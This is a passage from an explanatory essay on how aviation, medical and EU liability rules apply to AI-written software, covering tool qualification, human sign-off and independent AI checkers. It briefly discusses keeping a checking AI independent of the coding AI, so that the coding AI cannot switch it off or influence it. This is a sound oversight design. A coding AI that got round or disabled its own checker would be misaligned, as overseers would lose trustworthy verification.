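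A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* explains that a company must qualify a tool that removes, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires, unless the company verifies the tool's output. A coding agent could therefore write flight software without being qualified, as long as the company then verified the code as thoroughly as DO-178C requires.

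Tools are qualified at one of five levels, depending on what their mistakes could do. A tool that could put an error into level A software needs the strictest, TQL-1. A tool that could only miss an error usually needs the lightest, TQL-5, but it needs TQL-4 if the company also relies on it to skip other work on level A or B software. The same AI model could need TQL-1 if it writes code that nobody checks, but only TQL-5 if it reviews code.

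These rules suit a process in which an AI writes proofs and a proof kernel checks them. The company would have to qualify the kernel but not the AI, because the kernel verifies the AI's output. Another supplement, DO-333, lets companies use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. A proof checked by a sound kernel can meet that condition, unlike a language model's assessment of the code. Companies still have to run some tests on the aircraft's hardware.

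Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that AI-written code that nobody has properly reviewed has no path to certification. Their system checks AI-written Java with established formal-verification tools, without requiring the developer to read the formal models. They describe the resulting evidence as a step towards certification, but a company would still have to show that the models faithfully represent the code.

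### Could a company qualify an AI reviewer?

At the lightest level, a company has to state what it needs the tool to do and show that the tool does it. This is simple for a program that records which lines the tests have run. It is much harder for an AI reviewer, because no current model could meet the requirement "finds every error".

A narrower requirement might be that the AI report every loop that could run forever. By the 3/*n* rule, it would have to get 3,000 randomly chosen cases right in a row to support the claim that it misses at most one in a thousand. The result would apply only to the version of the model tested. For tools qualified under the previous standard, the FAA expects companies to analyse the effect of any change to the tool or its operating environment, then verify or qualify it again. A company using an AI over the internet would need its supplier to keep one version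 unchanged for years.

Qualification is meant to show that a tool works consistently, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). A review tool that approved a change one day and rejected it the next would have difficulty qualifying. According to a user group at EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, test cases at the two strictest levels should also come from people who did not develop the tool.

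Regulators have begun to write rules for AI, but mostly for AI that helps operate aircraft and manage air traffic. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first proposal. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI, which includes coding agents, for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that it would classify AI by how much authority it has, and it would also include human oversight. None of this settles how to qualify a language model that checks code, so a company that wanted to qualify one would have to make its case under the 2011 tool rules.

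### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, also requires more design and verification work when a failure could do more harm. Class A software cannot cause injury, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could cause a serious injury or death. The standard does not require a person to read every line. It addresses its requirements to "the manufacturer", which decides which part of the organisation does each task.

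The FDA's guidance on software validation says that people find it extremely difficult to validate their own work, so it recommends an independent evaluation where possible, especially for high-risk software. Staff who did not work on the design can do this evaluation. The guidance leaves final responsibility with the manufacturer.

In September 2025 the FDA finalised separate guidance on computer software assurance, which covers the software companies use to make devices and manage their quality, not the software inside the devices. The guidance lets companies choose their checks according to the risk and encourages them to use automatic logs as evidence instead of paperwork. The agency still wants the records to identify who did the testing. A device maker could therefore automate much of the checking, but would still have to make clear who was in charge.

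### Liability without fault

Most software needs no regulator's approval, so the law mainly affects it after something goes wrong. New European Union rules will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A manufacturer is "any natural or legal person" who develops a product or sells it under their own name. This includes companies and individual programmers, but not AI models. Manufacturers are liable even if they were not careless, and they cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied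 outside a business.

A claimant has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused the damage. A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. They do not have to explain how an AI system works.

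The directive contains no general defence for a company that reviewed its code carefully. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Its own engineers' knowledge is irrelevant. Better AI reviewers could therefore narrow this defence. A company whose engineers had read every line might still be liable for a bug they missed if a widely available AI could have found it.

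Companies also remain responsible for their updates and for failing to supply security updates needed to keep a product safe. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, so a fault that stays hidden as long as the midpoint bug did can still fall within the limit.

The new rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, breaches of privacy, or damage to property used only for work. If an online shop sends refunds to the wrong people, responsibility will usually depend on contracts and other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports, for example, that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

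Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country acts, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company. Januschewsky has a personal interest, because he builds his own tools with Claude Code and is about to let other people test one of his apps. If he supplies it commercially, he will be its manufacturer even if an AI wrote all the code.

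The EU had also planned separate liability rules for AI, but the European Commission withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while centre-right members argued that existing AI law was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers duties while their software is in use. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Most of the Act's other duties, including security requirements for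 the products, are due to start in December 2027. A company could use AI to investigate and draft the reports, but the company would still be responsible for missing a deadline.

### A model cannot be sued

Many people think a person will still have to approve software because only a person can be held to account if it fails. An AI model has no money to pay damages, no licence to lose and no career to protect, so nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it or compensates the victim.

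That argument shows that someone other than the model must be responsible, but not that this person must check the software. Companies already answer for automated processes that nobody inspects from moment to moment, such as a bank's overnight calculation of interest. They can hold money, lose licences and dismiss managers. Under European product law, a company can be the responsible party, and the aviation and medical standards let companies give much of the checking to tools.

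Liability may encourage a company to replace its human reviewers. Suppose a review team costs €500,000 a year and prevents €300,000 of damage that an AI reviewer would miss. A company that had to pay for all the damage would save €200,000 by dismissing the team. If the team prevented €700,000 of such damage, the company would keep the team. Liability gives companies a reason to use whichever checks work best for their cost, whether people or machines perform them.

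Liability works less well for a company that cannot pay. A start-up with €1 million that causes €50 million of damage can cover only 2 per cent of it, so it has little financial reason to prevent the rest. Compulsory insurance would help, because victims could claim from the insurer. The insurer could also charge more for risky software or require the company to use audited tools. But it would need data on how often such software fails, and coding agents change so quickly that past claims may be a poor guide.

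Money is a poor remedy for a death, which is a good reason to demand evidence before an aircraft flies instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. But a human check is worth requiring only where it improves that evidence.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation they had little practice handling.

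Some companies require a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code. If that engineer has ten minutes to review a change that takes two hours to understand, the rule gives the company someone to blame but does little to prevent failures. It may even make the software less safe if everyone else assumes the engineer has checked it.

A signature is evidence that software works only if the signer can tell good software from bad. Suppose nine releases in ten are sound. A signer who stops half of the faulty releases and none of the sound ones raises the share of approved releases that are sound from 90 to about 95 per cent. A signer who cannot tell the difference and approves everything leaves it at 90 per cent.

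This problem is older than AI. NASA describes its large software systems as too big and complex for any one person to understand fully. Anyone who approved such a system had to rely on other people's work. That was reasonable when the approver knew how those people had checked the system and could question them.

A signer can do something similar with AI, if the company gives them evidence they can understand. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes that, before anyone writes code, a person approve a list of what the software must be shown to do. Before release, the same person would read and approve a report of what the checks established, what failed and what nobody verified. Both documents grow with the number of requirements, so they can stay readable even when the code isn't.

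In this proposal, the AI that checks the code must be independent of the AI that wrote it. The checking AI has no access to the coding AI's reasoning, cannot be switched off by it, and is not rewarded for approving the code. These conditions adapt IEEE 1012, an existing standard for independent verification that calls for technical, managerial and financial independence.

Sion and April tested the independent checking but not the reports. AI agents wrote three small services five times each, and all 15 programs were correct. A release gate that blocked any program with a failed check would still have stopped 14 of them. Many of the failures came from a fault in the researchers' test software, and correcting it reduced the blocked programs to eight. One of the coding agents had correctly diagnosed the fault when it refused to change its program. Someone who saw the disputed tests, rather than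 only the word "block", could have investigated.

A signer also needs enough time and the power to refuse without being punished for delaying a release. A company can test whether sign-off works by occasionally planting a serious problem in the evidence and recording whether the signer stops the release. If signers almost never do, the company should change the process or stop presenting the signature as a safety check.

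### Who decides what "correct" means?

Certified software still needs someone to choose the right requirements. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, points out that DO-178C relies on a separate process to supply them. If those requirements are bad, a company that follows the standard may implement them correctly and still produce bad software.

Sometimes experts can settle what the requirements should be, for example by calculating how much force a wing can bear. In other cases the choice depends on values. Suppose 100 people vote for three candidates and rank them as follows:

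| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| 35 | Cara | Ben | Ana |
| 25 | Ben | Cara | Ana |

Three reasonable rules give three different winners:

- If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Ana wins with 40.
- If the last-placed candidate drops out and those votes go to the voters' next choice, Ben drops out and Cara beats Ana by 60 to 40.
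- If the winner is whoever would beat each rival in a two-way contest, Ben wins. He beats Ana by 60 to 40 and Cara by 65 to 35.

An AI could write a program for each of the three voting rules and prove them all correct, but more mathematics would not show which rule to use. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people consider fair. Choosing a voting rule therefore means deciding which of those conditions to give up.

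An AI could explain the consequences of each rule and might accurately predict which one most citizens would prefer. It would still lack the authority to impose that rule, just as an opinion poll cannot replace an election. A parliament could delegate the choice to an AI, but would then be responsible for delegating it. Engineers also have no more authority over election law than other citizens.

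Engineers often choose what software should do by accident, because laws and customers leave gaps. An election law might not specify what to do with a ballot marked with a tick instead of a cross. Whoever writes the counting program has to handle it somehow, and in a close election that choice could determine the winner. A good engineer would notice the gap and ask the election authority, and a coding agent should do the same.

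Current agents sometimes miss questions that a rule leaves open. In an example of their proposed list, Sion and April include a rule that users can read only their own documents, and ask whether an administrator may read everyone's. None of the AI checkers in their experiment flagged that question. It is partly about privacy, so whoever is responsible for the documents should answer it, not the agent that writes the code.

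Elections also show that the people who judge the evidence must sometimes come from outside the organisation that runs the software. The losing side has little reason to trust a proof that the winner's government commissioned. The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack therefore proposed that voting systems be "software-independent", meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots make this possible, because officials can count a random sample by hand while observers from every party watch.
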